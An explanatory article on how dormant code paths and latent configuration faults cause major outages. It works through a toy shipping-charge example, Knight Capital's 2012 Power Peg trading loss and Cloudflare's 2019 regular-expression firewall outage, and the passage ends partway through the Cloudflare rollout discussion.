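# Dormant code and configuration faults behind major outages

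## What a dormant path is and why testing misses it

A dormant path is code or a setting that is present in a live computer system but that nothing runs or uses, so any fault in it has had no chance to show. Several of the largest computer outages since 2012 began when an ordinary change brought such a path into use and exposed a fault that had been in the system for weeks or years. These outages stopped trading, air travel or large parts of the web. In 2012, a reused on/off setting at the US trading firm Knight Capital started code that had been unused since 2003. In 2025, dormant faults led to a series of outages at the internet company Cloudflare. Engineers have found the same kind of fault in the software that trains, tests and serves AI models.

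The faults are often only a line or two long. It is harder to explain why competent engineers missed them despite tests, reviews and careful release procedures.

### One small program

Suppose that an online shop works out its delivery charges, in euros, with the following program.

```
grams = weight of the parcel in grams

if old_carrier is on:
    charge = 1.20 * grams
else:
    charge = 0.0015 * grams

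if grams > 30000:
    charge = charge + heavy_fee[country]

if charge > 100:
    hold the order and email the staff
```

A code path is the sequence of instructions that a program follows for a given input and settings. With `old_carrier` off, a two-kilogram parcel goes through the `else` line, costs 3 euros and skips everything below. Configuration is data that changes what a program does without changing its code. Here it consists of the table of heavy-parcel fees and the value of `old_carrier`, both in a file that the staff can edit. `old_carrier` is a flag, which is a setting, usually on or off, that decides which code path runs. Flags are popular because they let a team change a system's behaviour without changing code, as Hodgson (2017) writes in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, but he warns that they add complexity and that teams should limit their number.

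Nobody has turned `old_carrier` on for three years. When the shop stopped using that carrier, the developers switched the flag off but kept the two lines. At the time the program worked in kilograms, and 1.20 euros per kilogram was the right price. Later a developer changed the unit to grams and corrected the line that every order used, but missed the old carrier's line. This is a latent fault, a defect already in the system that has not yet caused a visible failure. On the old path a two-kilogram parcel would now cost 2,400 euros instead of 2.40.

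Then the shop signs with its old carrier again, and a manager turns the flag on, as instructed. Her action is the trigger, the often correct and routine event that makes a latent fault take effect. An outsider might blame the manager. In *Why Cloud Reliability Depends on Imperfect Software*, Kretchmar (2026), a technology chief at the cloud company Akamai, recalls a television expert who could not yet tell whether a cloud outage came from operator error or a cyberattack. The cause turned out to be a latent defect. Kretchmar adds that some operator errors do damage mainly because they trigger such a defect. He calls latent defects a frequent cause of outages but gives no count.

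The events that trigger dormant faults are often ordinary. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes three faults that engineers compared at a 2017 workshop, all caught by their companies before they grew into full outages. In each case, the weakness had been present for weeks or months before a minor event or nearly normal conditions set it off. One team wanted to set up a single test server, but a default setting applied the change to the whole fleet. An automatic process then began to install a web-server program that would not start on several hundred machines. The site stayed up on a handful of servers whose update process happened to be broken.

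The last two lines of the shop's program are a guard, a check or limit meant to stop a fault from doing harm. With the old flag on, every parcel heavier than 83 grams costs more than 100 euros, so the guard holds nearly every order and no customer pays 2,400 euros. But no charge had ever passed 100 euros before, so the guard had never held an order, and nobody knows whether the email it sends still reaches anyone. If the mailbox closed last year, the shop has stopped selling without its staff knowing. Designers also have to decide what happens when a guard breaks. A guard that fails open lets the work continue without the check, and one that fails closed blocks it.

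A staged rollout and a kill switch would also have helped. In a staged rollout, the shop releases a change to a few machines or customers first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. The manager's change reached every customer at once. A kill switch quickly turns off one component or rule, often everywhere at once. Here, switching `old_carrier` off again would serve as the kill switch, once somebody knew to do it. Afterwards, the shop may write a postmortem, an account of an incident usually written by the organisation that had it.

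### Three ways for a path to go unused

The shop's program has three dormant paths, and they got that way for different reasons.

The old-carrier line is no longer used. It once worked, but that doesn't show it would work now, because the rest of the program has changed around it. Kretchmar writes that even if a team freezes a program's task and method, changes in the system around it can cause unexpected behaviour. The obvious remedy is to delete the unused code. arc42's *Feature toggles*, an entry in a reference on software quality, gives a lifespan of days to weeks for a flag that hides an unfinished feature. It advises developers to set a reminder on the day they create the flag, and to remove both the flag and the dead path afterwards. But deletion takes time, and the unused lines do no visible harm. According to the treatise *How Complex Systems Fail*, cost is the main limit on removing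 latent failures, and it is also hard to see beforehand how any one of them might contribute to an accident.

A shop's program has code that adds a surcharge for parcels above 30 kilograms. The code has never run, because the shop's heaviest product weighs 12 kilograms and no order has reached that line. Suppose the fee table has no row for Portugal. The program will crash the first time a customer in Lisbon orders a cast-iron stove, on a line that has been wrong since it was written. Deleting the line wouldn't help, because the shop will need it as soon as it sells stoves.

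The 100-euro check is a safeguard that has not yet been needed. Safeguards run only when something else has already gone wrong, so a fault in one adds to an existing failure. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, warns engineers who build a reduced mode for times of overload that "the code path you never use is the code path that (often) doesn't work". It recommends regularly running a small number of servers close to overload to exercise that path. A kill switch also needs to be used on purpose, because nobody touches it on ordinary days.

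### Why tests pass

A test that runs a dormant path directly can still miss its fault. When the shop used its old carrier, the developers wrote a test that gave the old line of code a weight of 2 and expected a charge of 2.40. That test still passes because the line works as it always did. The fault is that the program now supplies the weight in grams, while the line expects a different unit.

Most dormant paths have no test for the combination of settings that matters. Each on/off flag doubles the number of combinations, so twenty flags give 1,048,576. Testing them all at one second each would take about 12 days, and with thirty flags it would take 34 years. arc42 describes the result of not removing flags as a "combinatorial explosion of code paths".

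The problem is usually smaller than these totals suggest. The shop's old-carrier fault appears whenever that one flag is on, regardless of the other nineteen, so a single test with the flag on and the weight in grams would find it. A fault that needs two particular settings together is harder to find, but twenty flags have only 760 possible pairs of settings and each run covers 190 of them, so a modest set of runs can cover every pair. The large number of combinations matters for faults that need several settings at once, and for teams that have never listed their flags and so cannot choose which combinations to try.

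Some conditions can't realistically be tested. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article by a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud business, describes a program that requests memory and, if the request fails, tries a second, slower method. A tester can force the first request to fail, but in real use it fails because the machine has almost run out of memory, and the second method then has to work while everything else on the machine is short of memory too. Years may pass before a customer's machine runs short at the exact moment that triggers the second method, and by then the engineers who wrote it will probably have forgotten how it worked.

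The same article describes an outage of Amazon's retail website around 2001. Amazon had begun to show delivery speeds next to its products, and since a page could list 25 or more products, the database behind the feature could not keep up. The team added a cache of stored answers to each web server, with a fallback that queried the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for some months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up and took down the whole site. Amazon's warehouses relied on the same database, so they stopped work worldwide until engineers fixed the problem. According to the article, simulating a cache failure in a test would not have exposed the fault, because the harm required failures on many machines at once. Without the fallback, the site would have stayed up but not shown delivery speeds.

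### What a staged rollout can find

A staged rollout uses real traffic, so it can catch things that no tester imagined. How much it catches is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that any one request carries an input that exposes the fault. One request misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the requests are independent, N of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the rollout finds the fault with probability

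1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an input that triggers a fault turns up once in 15 million requests, the formula gives a rollout of one million requests about a 6% chance of finding the fault. About 94 such rollouts in 100 would look clean. The rollout would need roughly 10 million requests for an even chance of finding the fault, and about 45 million for a 95% chance.

An input that appears once in 15 million requests can still come up often over the life of a service. O'Reilly's *Wrapping Up*, the end of a chapter in the software handbook *Release It!*, gives the example of a small service that handles ten million requests a day, or 10.95 billion in three years. That service would meet the one-in-15-million input about 730 times. A rollout of one million requests covers less than two and a half hours of its traffic and would probably miss the input. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* reports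 that theoretical edge cases became regular occurrences as Amazon's systems grew.

The formula also overestimates how likely a rollout is to catch a fault. It assumes that early requests resemble later ones, but the sequence arc42 recommends starts with the company's own staff and then moves to a small percentage of users. If only one customer in Japan sends the dangerous input, the rollout will not trigger the fault until it reaches that customer. Someone also has to notice the failure, and one failed request in a million can easily look like noise on a chart of error rates.

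For an input that does not exist yet, p is zero, and the formula gives zero for every N. The shop could release its heavy-parcel line to all its customers, watch it for ten years and learn nothing, because no customer can order a parcel that heavy. When the shop lists its first stove, p rises above zero even though the program has not changed. A flag that stays off during a rollout has the same effect, because no amount of traffic will run the path behind it.

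### Older names for the problem, and the evidence

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), James Reason, a psychologist who studied disasters such as Chernobyl, described "latent failures", which are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time until it combines with a local trigger to get through a system's defences. He later preferred the term "latent conditions" because a decision can create such a condition without being an error in itself, as Larouzee and Le Coze explain in *Good and bad reasons* (2020). For software, the STELLA workshop proposed the term "dark debt" for weaknesses that arise from interactions between distant parts of a system and that nobody recognises until something goes wrong. The workshop's examples include Knight Capital.

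Reason and SNAFUcatchers disagree about whether anyone can find these faults in time. Reason thought that people with enough access and knowledge could assess latent failures in advance, but that the local triggers were nearly impossible to foresee in full. He accepted that his idea would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident. SNAFUcatchers hold that dark debt is invisible until an anomaly reveals it and that no specific countermeasure exists. When critics recommend better design, review and testing, SNAFUcatchers reply that the failed systems had already been through all three. That reply is weaker than it looks, because a team can test thoroughly without ever turning on the old flag. Anyone who tried the shop's old carrier would have found the fault. Amazon's simultaneous cache failure fits the SNAFUcatchers view much better.

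Most of what outsiders know about such outages comes from postmortems by the organisations that had them. These are often the only source, though a regulator or an independent reviewer has also investigated in a few cases. SNAFUcatchers studied how their partner companies hold postmortem reviews and found that the reviews concentrate on technical detail and rarely look into staffing, management or the pace of releases. After large losses the reviews become more scripted, and participants sometimes deliberately avoid certain topics. SNAFUcatchers describe the public versions as "pale and stale" compared with what insiders understand.

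A published postmortem is therefore fairly trustworthy about which line failed and what set it off, because the company's engineers had the code and the logs, and customers can compare the stated times and symptoms with what they saw. Its explanation of why nobody noticed the fault is less trustworthy, because it could embarrass the company and outsiders can seldom check it. If a postmortem doesn't mention deadlines or ignored warnings, there may still have been some. Postmortems are also a poor guide to how common these faults are, since a fault that an engineer quietly deleted, or that was never triggered, seldom leaves any public record.

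## Knight Capital, 2012: a reused flag starts code unused since 2003

In about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had asked for, and lost more than $460 million on them. The trades came from a server running code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings and what Knight had to pay. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The order describes the code and the missing controls in detail but includes little about how the work looked to the engineers who did it, because its purpose was to show which rules Knight had broken.

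### The router and the code left in it

Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell shares and earns the difference between the two prices. It handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders. The exchange hoped to win back trading it had lost to market makers, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). The SEC approved the programme on 3 July to start on 1 August, and Knight wanted its customers to be able to take part from the first day.

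That meant changing SMARS, Knight's high-speed order router, which ran on eight servers. SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and could split them into smaller "child" orders for different trading venues. For example, it could do this when a customer wanted 1,000 shares and no single seller was offering that many at a good price. SMARS therefore had to keep track of how much of each parent order it had already filled.

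SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which also sent child orders. A counter added up the shares that the child orders had bought or sold, and Power Peg stopped once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where the right flag could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it, which disabled the counter inside Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, and the fault had no effect at the time because nobody was using the function.

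In 2012 the developers meant to replace Power Peg with code for the retail programme, and they reused Power Peg's flag. An order with the flag set to "yes" would start the retail function on a server with the new code, but Power Peg on a server with the old code. Reusing the flag was safe only if the new code reached every server. If they had used a new flag, a server that missed the update would probably have ignored the flag or rejected the order.

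From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to a few servers at a time on successive days, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The staged rollout had little chance of exposing the fault, because the retail programme had not started and orders presumably had no reason to carry the flag before 1 August.

### One order for 1,000 shares

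The SEC did not publish Knight's code, but it described the code in enough detail to write a simplified version. Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and Power Peg sends child orders for 100 shares each. Before 2005, it would have worked roughly like this.

```
filled = 0
while filled < 1000:
    send a child order for 100 shares
    filled = filled + shares just bought
```

The last line is the counter. After the first child order, `filled` is 100, which is less than 1,000, so the program sends another. After the tenth, `filled` is 1,000 and the program stops. We can now move the counter to an earlier point.

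```
filled = 0
filled = filled + shares just bought
while filled < 1000:
    send a child order for 100 shares
```

The counter runs only once, before the program has bought anything, so `filled` stays at 0. After every child order, the program compares 0 with 1,000 and sends another, even though the customer has had all the shares since the tenth order.

| Child order | Counter in its old place | Counter moved |
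|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 bought, 100 counted, continue | 100 bought, 0 counted, continue |
| 10th | 1,000 bought, 1,000 counted, stop | 1,000 bought, 0 counted, continue |
| 11th | never sent | 1,100 bought, 0 counted, continue |
| 18,900th | never sent | 1.89 million bought, 0 counted, continue |

The last row is based on what happened that day. The SEC counted about 4 million completed trades from 212 parent orders, or roughly 18,900 per order. The average trade was for about 99 shares, so child orders of 100 shares are realistic. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, the trades come to about seven a second per parent order. At that pace, the invented customer's order would have been filled in under two seconds, and Knight would have made all the remaining trades with its own money. The real orders varied, and the SEC did not publish their sizes or say how long each one ran.

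One part of Knight's system did register that the parent orders were full. It did not pass this information to SMARS.

### The 45 minutes

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the retail orders correctly, but orders that reached the eighth with the flag set started Power Peg. By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

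Closing those positions was expensive because Knight's own orders had moved the prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of these, it accounted for over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). The exchange cancelled only trades at prices 30% or more away from the opening level. These were in six of the 140 securities it reviewed, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, and Knight had to honour its other trades.

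The next day Knight announced a loss of $440 million, which Popper (2012) put at about $10 million a minute. In October the firm raised the figure to $461.1 million.

During those 45 minutes, Knight's staff looked for the cause while SMARS was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which put Power Peg back on those servers too. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so more parent orders started Power Peg and the losses grew.

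When a software release causes trouble, engineers often go back to the last version that worked. Knight's old version had run for years without trouble, but with the flag off. Removing the new code brought back the old code while the flag was still on, a combination Knight had never run since it moved the counter. Clearing the flag from incoming orders would probably have stopped new ones from starting Power Peg, and disconnecting SMARS would have stopped everything. The SEC found that Knight's technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC did not record when they removed the new code or how many of the 212 orders came afterwards, so nobody outside the firm can tell how much of the loss the removal caused.

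### The emails, the risk limits and the reviews

At about 8:01 a.m., SMARS began processing retail orders for trading before normal hours. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The early orders were separate from the 212 that caused the damage, and the SEC did not explain why they produced an error message while the later ones started Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to find the cause.

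John Allspaw, who works in web operations, questions whether the 97 emails naming abandoned code were as hard to overlook as they seem in hindsight. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), he asks whether the system had ever sent such emails before and whether the recipients trusted them. The SEC traced these 97 to the faulty deployment, so this particular error was probably new, but the same system may have sent other kinds of rejection emails every morning. If it did, leaving them unread was an ordinary habit.

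Knight had checks against mistaken orders in the systems that received customers' orders, managed orders internally and filled some orders inside the firm, all of which came before SMARS. The 212 parent orders were genuine customer orders, so they passed those checks. The error arose in SMARS, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A price limit inside the router kept some orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not cover orders that, like the 212, arrived before the open for the opening auction.

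The surplus trades went into Knight's 33 Account, which held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the systems that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect on them. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in total.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. They were watching PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which displayed positions after trades had happened and could not block orders. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to memorize them. It also ran late when trading was heavy, and its figures that morning were inaccurate. Because the account mixed trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Elsewhere in the firm, Knight had an automatic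 stop that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when their results passed a set limit.

Knight had reviewed its controls a year earlier. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires firms that send orders directly to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that exceed a preset capital limit. Before the rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance department worked with business and technical staff to list the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later reviews did not cover whether Knight needed controls for deploying code or for unused code on its servers. A review that starts from a list of existing controls is unlikely to find missing controls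 or abandoned functions.

An earlier accident could have prompted a wider search. In October 2011, Knight used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. As with Power Peg, Knight had left something in a live system that it no longer needed. The firm responded by limiting the system's operating hours, making it stop quoting prices after a trade, and adding a line to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight fixed this problem but did not consider whether another system could send mistaken orders for another reason.

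### Whether a simple check would have caught it

The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a simple double-check of the deployment, or monitoring that included the emails, could have revealed the missed server and prevented the losses. It also found that if Knight had required a retest of Power Peg in 2005, it could have discovered that the counter no longer worked in that code.

A retest would plausibly have caught the fault, depending on the kind of test. A developer who ran one Power Peg order from start to finish would have seen that it did not stop. A test of the counter alone might well have passed, since the counter worked in its new place. Someone would also have had to realize that Power Peg could still run, two years after Knight had stopped using it.

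Commentators disagree about which lapse mattered most. In its press release on the settlement, the SEC (2013) named two critical missteps, moving the counter in 2005 and the faulty deployment in 2012. J. R. Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (jrvarma.in) adds the 2003 decision to leave the code in place. Varma considers the untested 2005 change the biggest failure and the missing second check in 2012 perhaps the least serious. The order of events supports him, because if Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003 or repaired it in 2005, the technician's mistake in 2012 would at worst have left one server unable to handle retail orders.

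In Kitchen Soap, Allspaw objects to this way of reasoning. He argues that statements about what Knight should have done describe events that did not happen, and do not explain why its engineers' choices seemed sensible to them at the time. He asks what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, and why Knight moved the counter at all. The order contains part of the answer to the second question, since Knight wanted the counter for another application. Allspaw also doubts that reviews guarantee safety, citing the US Space Shuttle's software, in which a review committee found worrying gaps although NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain it.

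The Shuttle comparison is weak because comparing the files on eight servers is far easier than finding every error in a large program. His point about the engineers is stronger. US aviation has a separate body that investigates accidents, while electronic trading had only the SEC, whose task was to establish whether Knight had broken SEC rules. No published account by the people who did the work answers his questions.

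Allspaw also thinks that phrases such as "reasonably designed" invite hindsight, since a design looks reasonable until it fails. A commenter, JC, replied that years before the accident the SEC had demanded limits at the point where orders leave the firm. Allspaw answered that ten trading firms would give ten different answers about the appropriate limit. That is probably true, but Knight's limits did not block orders at any level. A check at the router's exit would have worked even if nobody remembered Power Peg. In the invented example, it would have stopped the eleventh child order, which brought the total to 1,100 shares for a customer who had asked for 1,000.

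### Details that later accounts added

The Knight case has become a standard warning about old code, and Google researchers cite it in a 2015 paper on machine-learning systems. Some popular details, most commonly the purpose of Power Peg, do not come from the SEC's findings. Henrico Dolfing (2019) describes Power Peg as a test program that deliberately bought high and sold low to move prices, so that Knight could check its other trading programs in a controlled environment. The only source he lists is the SEC's order, which does not give Power Peg's purpose.

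In August 2012, before any official explanation, Nanex, a firm that researches trading data, suggested in a text reposted by TraderPlanet that Knight had accidentally released the software it used to test its market-making program. International Business Times reported that Nanex had studied trades in the energy company Exelon and found a pattern that lost about 15 cents on every pair of trades, some 40 times a second. Nanex's description of the pattern may be accurate, but the SEC's findings contradict its explanation. Knight had left an old function, Power Peg, on a server that should have received new code. Power Peg may once have been a testing tool, but this is unconfirmed.

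Dolfing's times and dates also conflict with the official ones. He says Knight shut down the router at 9:58 a.m., 28 minutes after the open, but the SEC found that the trading lasted about 45 minutes. He puts the approval of the retail programme in early June, but the SEC approved it on 3 July.

In August 2012, Bloomberg News cited two people who had heard the details as saying that the installation of a new program had reactivated old software, which then began "multiplying stock trades by one thousand". The first part matches what the SEC found 14 months later, but the old software, Power Peg, had no fixed multiple and kept trading. The figure may still be a fair description of the result. Knight traded an average of 1.87 million shares for each parent order, which would be a thousand times too many if the typical customer had wanted about 1,870 shares.

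### What happened to the firm and the rule

Knight's share price fell by 75% in two days, and at least two financial institutions temporarily stopped trading with the firm (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). On 6 August six investors, including the investment bank Jefferies and the trading firm Getco, invested $400 million in exchange for preferred stock convertible into 267 million ordinary shares, or about $1.50 a share. The shares had closed at $10.33 on the day before the accident. The deal gave the investors most of the company. Knight reported a loss of $764.3 million for the quarter, including a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position. In July 2013 it merged with Getco to form KCG Holdings.

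Knight settled with the SEC in October 2013, in the first enforcement action under the market access rule. It paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost on the trades. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its order routers, capital limits, incident response, and software development and deployment. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC's approval.

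The passages of the rule on which the SEC relied require a firm to manage the "financial, regulatory, and other risks" of its access to the market. They do not mention unused code, but the SEC read them to cover old functions left on live servers. It found that Knight had broken the rule because it had no adequate controls to prevent code it no longer meant to use from being activated, and no written protocol for testing such code after changing it. The SEC did not order firms to delete old code. A firm could keep unused code such as Power Peg on its servers if it had controls against starting it by accident and retested it after changes.

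Although the SEC's order bound only Knight, the law firm WilmerHale's note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to check their own controls and annual certifications against the SEC's allegations. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, instead signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC did not accept this as equivalent, but found that the wording was a drafting mistake and that Joyce had believed he was certifying the controls themselves.

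## Cloudflare, July 2019: a regular expression meets a missing processor limit

On 2 July 2019 a new security rule used up the processors of Cloudflare's servers worldwide. For 27 minutes, people who tried to open a website behind Cloudflare got an error page. Traffic fell by 82% at the worst point, according to a notice Cloudflare (2019) published the same day. Unlike the faulty code at Knight, which had been idle for nine years, Cloudflare's faulty rule was new that day, and the older weaknesses were in the systems and practices around it. Engineers had mistakenly removed a limit on processor time some weeks earlier, the program that ran the rule had never guaranteed its running time, and staff seldom used the emergency route into their own systems.

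The fullest account is *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, by Cloudflare's chief technology officer (Graham-Cumming, 2019). He had written the firewall that failed and is frank about its faults, but he says much less about how his colleagues came to remove the processor limit.

### What a firewall rule checks

Cloudflare's servers, in more than 180 cities, sit between websites and their visitors and check each request before passing it on. Part of the check is a web application firewall (WAF), a program that compares each request with rules describing known attacks. Cloudflare's *Making the WAF 40% faster* (2020) gives a toy example of such a rule, which decodes the main text of a request, converts it to lowercase, and drops the request if the text contains a zero byte followed by the word "evil".

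The WAF had thousands of rules and ran most of them on nearly every request. Almost all requests are harmless, but the firewall can establish that only by checking that none of the rules match. In *Story Time* (Graham-Cumming and Bluehs, 2022), a recorded conversation with the manager of the firewall team, Graham-Cumming remarks that firewalls mostly "do a large amount of work to do nothing".

Many rules describe the text they look for with a regular expression, a short notation for patterns. Pike and Kernighan (2007) explain in *A Regular Expression Matcher* that most characters in a regular expression stand for themselves, so the pattern `print` finds "print" inside "printer". A few have special meanings, such as the full stop, which matches any single character, and the asterisk, which means "zero or more of the thing before", so `.*` matches any stretch of text, including an empty one.

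The 2 July rule was part of an update against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page that other people then open. The harmful part of its long regular expression simplifies to `.*.*=.*`, which matches anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything. The second `.*` is redundant because `.*=.*` matches exactly the same texts.

Ordinary traffic could reach the `.*.*=.*` part of the pattern. The expression first requires a quotation mark, a digit, a minus sign or one of a few other symbols and words, and everything between that and the `.*.*=.*` is optional, so one digit in a request was enough.

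### Matching "x=x" by hand

The three `.*` pieces can be labelled A, B and C, so that the pattern is A, B, an equals sign, C. The matching program, called the engine, works from left to right. Each `.*` is greedy, which means that it first takes as much text as it can. If the rest of the pattern then fails to match, the engine backtracks. It returns to the most recent piece that can give up a character, shortens it by one and tries again. On the text "x=x", the process goes as follows.

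| Try | A takes | B takes | Next in the text | Is it an equals sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x=x | nothing | end of text | no |
| 2 | x= | x | end of text | no |
| 3 | x= | nothing | x | no |
| 4 | x | =x | end of text | no |
| 5 | x | = | x | no |
| 6 | x | nothing | = | yes, and C takes the last x |

Each try takes several small operations, and Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps in all. He then lengthens the text by adding x's after the equals sign. The next table lists his step counts and the number of ways the engine has to try dividing the text.

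| Text | Divisions tried | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x=x | 6 | 23 |
| x=xx | 10 | 33 |
| x=xxx | 15 | 45 |
| x= followed by 20 x's | 253 | 555 |
| 20 x's, no equals sign | 1,771 | 4,067 |

With n x's after the equals sign, there are (n + 2)(n + 3)/2 divisions, and the first four step counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15. Doubling the length of a long text therefore roughly quadruples the work. A thousand x's would take just over a million steps.

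The last row is worse because every division fails. Starting from the first character, the engine tries 231 ways of dividing twenty x's between A and B. A match may begin anywhere in the text, so the engine starts again from the second character and tries 210 more, and so on to the end, for a total of 1,771. A thousand x's with no equals sign would mean about 168 million divisions. Cloudflare's full rule could begin a match only at a digit, a quotation mark or another of its listed symbols, so the work needed for a real request depended on how many of these it contained.

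Text that does not match is therefore the slowest for this pattern to process, and most text that a firewall checks does not match. Cloudflare has said that the rule backtracked enormously on "certain HTTP requests", but has not given examples or their share of the traffic.

Kumabe and Uezato (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences*, class the running time as quadratic, which matches the fourfold growth in the first four rows. Cloudflare's 2020 article overstates it as exponential, which would mean that each extra character multiplied the work. Avoiding exponential patterns is not enough to prevent outages, though Kumabe and Uezato write that many people believe it is. In 2016, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow went down because an expression that looked for blank characters at the start or end of a text made 20,000 + 19,999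 + 19,998 and so on checks, about 200 million in total.

Cloudflare ruled out an attack within 18 minutes, although Kumabe and Uezato describe both outages as successful attacks. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on slow regular expressions, treats both as reliability failures with no attacker involved.

### The method from 1968

Programmers had known for half a century how to avoid backtracking. In 1968 Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a method that reads each character of the text once. His paper, *Regular Expression Search Algorithm*, says earlier searches were slow because they backed up after a partly successful match. Thompson's program instead kept a list of every place in the pattern that the match could have reached.

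On "x=x" the list starts with A and B, since A may be empty. After the first x the list is still A and B. The equals sign could belong to A or B, or match the equals sign in the pattern, so C joins the list. C may be empty, so the match is already complete and the engine can stop. On twenty x's with no equals sign, the engine reads twenty characters with A and B on the list each time, then reports no match. The matching time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

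Pike and Kernighan ran a pattern with several `.*` pieces on a 4-megabyte file. A backtracking search took about 20 seconds, and a program that did not backtrack took less than a tenth of a second.

Backtracking survived partly because it was simple and usually fast enough. According to Pike and Kernighan, Thompson himself used it in later text editors, since the patterns people typed rarely caused trouble. Later engines also added features that Thompson's method does not cover, such as backreferences, which require one part of a text to repeat what an earlier part matched. Kumabe and Uezato think it unlikely that any method as fast as Thompson's will ever work for all patterns with backreferences.

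Cloudflare's firewall used PCRE, a backtracking library with no protection against a runaway expression. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, a commentary on the postmortem, guessed that PCRE had come with Lua, the language the firewall was written in. Graham-Cumming and Bluehs give a different reason. After joining Cloudflare in 2011, Graham-Cumming wrote the firewall in a hurry and made it accept rules in the language of ModSecurity, an existing firewall, so that Cloudflare could import rules others had written. Those rules assumed PCRE. The firewall had therefore lacked a guarantee on running time for about as long as it had existed, and Cloudflare had gone six years without a global outage.

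### Twenty-seven minutes

An engineer merged the new rule at 13:31 UTC, after a colleague approved it. At 13:37 an automatic system built the rules and ran the tests, which passed. It released the change at 13:42.

The first alert came three minutes later, from an automatic test that checks the firewall from outside Cloudflare's network. Alerts from many other services followed, and a colleague told Graham-Cumming that Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic. Some staff suspected a new kind of attack. By 14:00 engineers had used live processor data from one machine to trace the problem to the WAF. At 14:02 somebody proposed using Cloudflare's worldwide kill switch, the "global terminate", on the WAF. A team member ran it at 14:07, and by 14:09 traffic and processor load were back to normal.

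Finding the cause took most of the 27 minutes. The first alert came after three minutes, and the diagnosis took another 15. Staff proposed using the kill switch two minutes later and took five more to get access to it. Recovery took the last two minutes.

The kill switch worked without anyone needing to know which rule was at fault. That was an advantage over Knight, whose staff wrongly guessed the cause, removed the new code from their servers and made things worse. The planned way of undoing a rule change would have been slow because it required two complete builds of the firewall.

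Using the switch made Cloudflare fail open, leaving its customers without a WAF from 14:07 until 14:52, though the company's other protections kept running. In that time engineers confirmed the cause and tested the repair in one city, after moving paying customers' traffic out of it. Before 14:07 Cloudflare had in effect failed closed, because the firewall was using up the processors and most requests, including harmless ones, got no answer.

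### Why "simulate" mode did not help, and why the rule went everywhere

Cloudflare released the new rule in "simulate" mode, in which a rule runs on real traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. This lets engineers count false alarms before they turn on blocking.

But Surfing Complexity points out that simulated rules still ran on the same machines as the rules in force, so a slow one took processor time from everything else there. Simulate mode protected customers from a rule that gave wrong answers, but the problem with the rule of 2 July was that it took too long. Its answers may have been correct.

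A staged rollout would have limited the damage. Cloudflare had one for software. New code went first to DOG, a location that only the company's employees use, then to PIG, which carried a small share of non-paying customers' traffic, then to three "Canary" locations that also served paying customers, and then to the rest of the world. The process took hours or days.

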